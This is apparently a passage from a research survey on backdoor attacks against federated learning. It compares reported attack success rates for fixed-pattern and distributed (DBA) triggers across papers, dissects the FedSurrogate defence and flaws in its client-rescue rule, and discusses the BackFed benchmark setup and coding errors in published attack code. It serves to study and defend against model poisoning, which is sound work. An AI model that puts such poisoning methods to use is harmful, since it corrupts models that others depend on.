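| Source | Attack | Malicious clients | Data split | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FedBAP* | Fixed pattern | 10% | IID | 3.5 |
| *FedBAP* | Fixed pattern | 10% | Unlike, parameter 0.9 | 93.4 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Fixed pattern | 20% | IID | 3.2 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Fixed pattern | 20% | Dirichlet, 0.3 | 5.1 |
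| Lyu and colleagues | DBA | 20% | Dirichlet, 0.3 | 10.6 |
| Ye and colleagues | DBA | 30% | Dirichlet, 0.1 | 91.9 |

The papers agree about IID data but disagree widely about non-IID data. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, attack success against FLAME never exceeded 18.6%, which Ye and colleagues would count as a successful defence if accuracy held up. Lyu and colleagues' attackers poisoned half of their data and trained for five passes, and Ye and colleagues' findings suggest that both choices make attacks easier for FLAME to stop. But *FedBAP*'s attackers also poisoned half of their data, and they got past FLAME. The papers also differ in local training length, network and method of splitting the data, so how much non-IID data matters remains unsettled, though every paper finds an effect in the same direction.

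### Throwing out fewer honest clients

A defence that stops a backdoor can still do harm by rejecting honest clients, who may be the only ones with certain data. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) designed *FedSurrogate* mainly to avoid this. They tested it against ordinary backdoors, DBA and *Neurotoxin* on four datasets with non-IID clients. They report that it wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of honest clients for every dataset and attack, compared with 31% to 32% for the nearest defence of similar strength. They also report attack success below 2.1% and main-task accuracy within three points of plain averaging.

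The defence has three stages.

1. The server finds the five layers on which clients' updates disagree most and clusters the clients by those layers alone. It trusts the largest cluster and suspects everyone else.
2. It scores every client by how well its weights agree with the overall direction of training and averages the scores over rounds. It uses them to remove clients from the trusted group and to rescue some of the suspects.
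3. For each client it still considers malicious, it replaces the suspicious layers with those of a similar trusted client and gives the result less weight.

Examining only a few layers should make the backdoor part larger relative to the rest, as the distance example requires. But class skew also makes honest clients disagree, especially in the last layer, so the layers with the most disagreement may not be the ones that carry the backdoor. Averaging scores over rounds helps only if the server sees the same clients repeatedly, as it would with a group of hospitals but not with millions of phones.

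The rescue rule depends heavily on a fixed cap. It readmits every suspect whose score is at or below the suspects' median or the cap, whichever is lower. If the median is lower, half of the suspects return, with reduced weight, even when all of them are malicious. The description is also inconsistent, as it says that honest clients score high and then rescues those that score low. The reported results may well be sound, but a reader could not confidently rebuild the defence from this description.

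### One common setup

*BackFed* tries to remove the differences in settings that make these papers hard to compare. Clients are picked at random, and 10% of them are malicious. The attack starts after the model has converged and runs for 300 rounds, and the server then trains for another 300 without it. Photographs are divided among clients by a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.5, while handwriting, tweets and Reddit posts are divided by author. The server has no clean data of its own, which excludes FLTrust as designed, and FLBuff would need a public dataset to meet that condition.

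The developers also found mistakes in published code other than A3FL's. Most attacks add the trigger after rescaling the image, although a real attacker would have to add it to the original picture. The code for another attack, 3DFed, computed distances wrongly in its version of the DeepSight defence, which made DeepSight look much worse at detecting 3DFed.

DBA was weaker than a whole trigger under these conditions, which may be partly because clients were selected at random. With ten malicious clients among 100 and ten drawn per round, about a third of rounds include no malicious client, and fewer than one in 100 include four or more. The four pieces of the trigger therefore almost never all arrive in the same round, and honest training weakens each one in between. In Xie and colleagues' repeated attack, all four arrived in every round. Selection may not be the whole explanation, because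 the 2026 audit also used random selection and found that the split trigger roughly matched the whole one once its clients trained for long enough.

A shared setup can still be unrealistic. Compromising 10% of the 660,120 Twitter users in *BackFed*'s collection would mean taking over about 66,000 accounts, whereas CollaPois used at most 56 clients in its experiments on tweets.

### IID data as a control

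Newer papers still use IID splits, but mainly as a point of comparison. *FedBAP*, Ye and colleagues, and Lyu and colleagues all report IID results alongside non-IID ones, and *BackFed* can also divide its data uniformly. Comparing the two settings shows that FLAME's success depends on the data. IID results alone can no longer support a claim about detection in real federations.

Most papers still simulate the differences between clients, even when the real ones are available. The tweets and handwriting used to test CollaPois come from identifiable users and writers, but Lai and colleagues divided both datasets with a Dirichlet split to control the skew. That was reasonable for measuring the effect of class mix, but it leaves out the other ways real people's data differ and any link between who a person is and whether an attacker can reach their phone.
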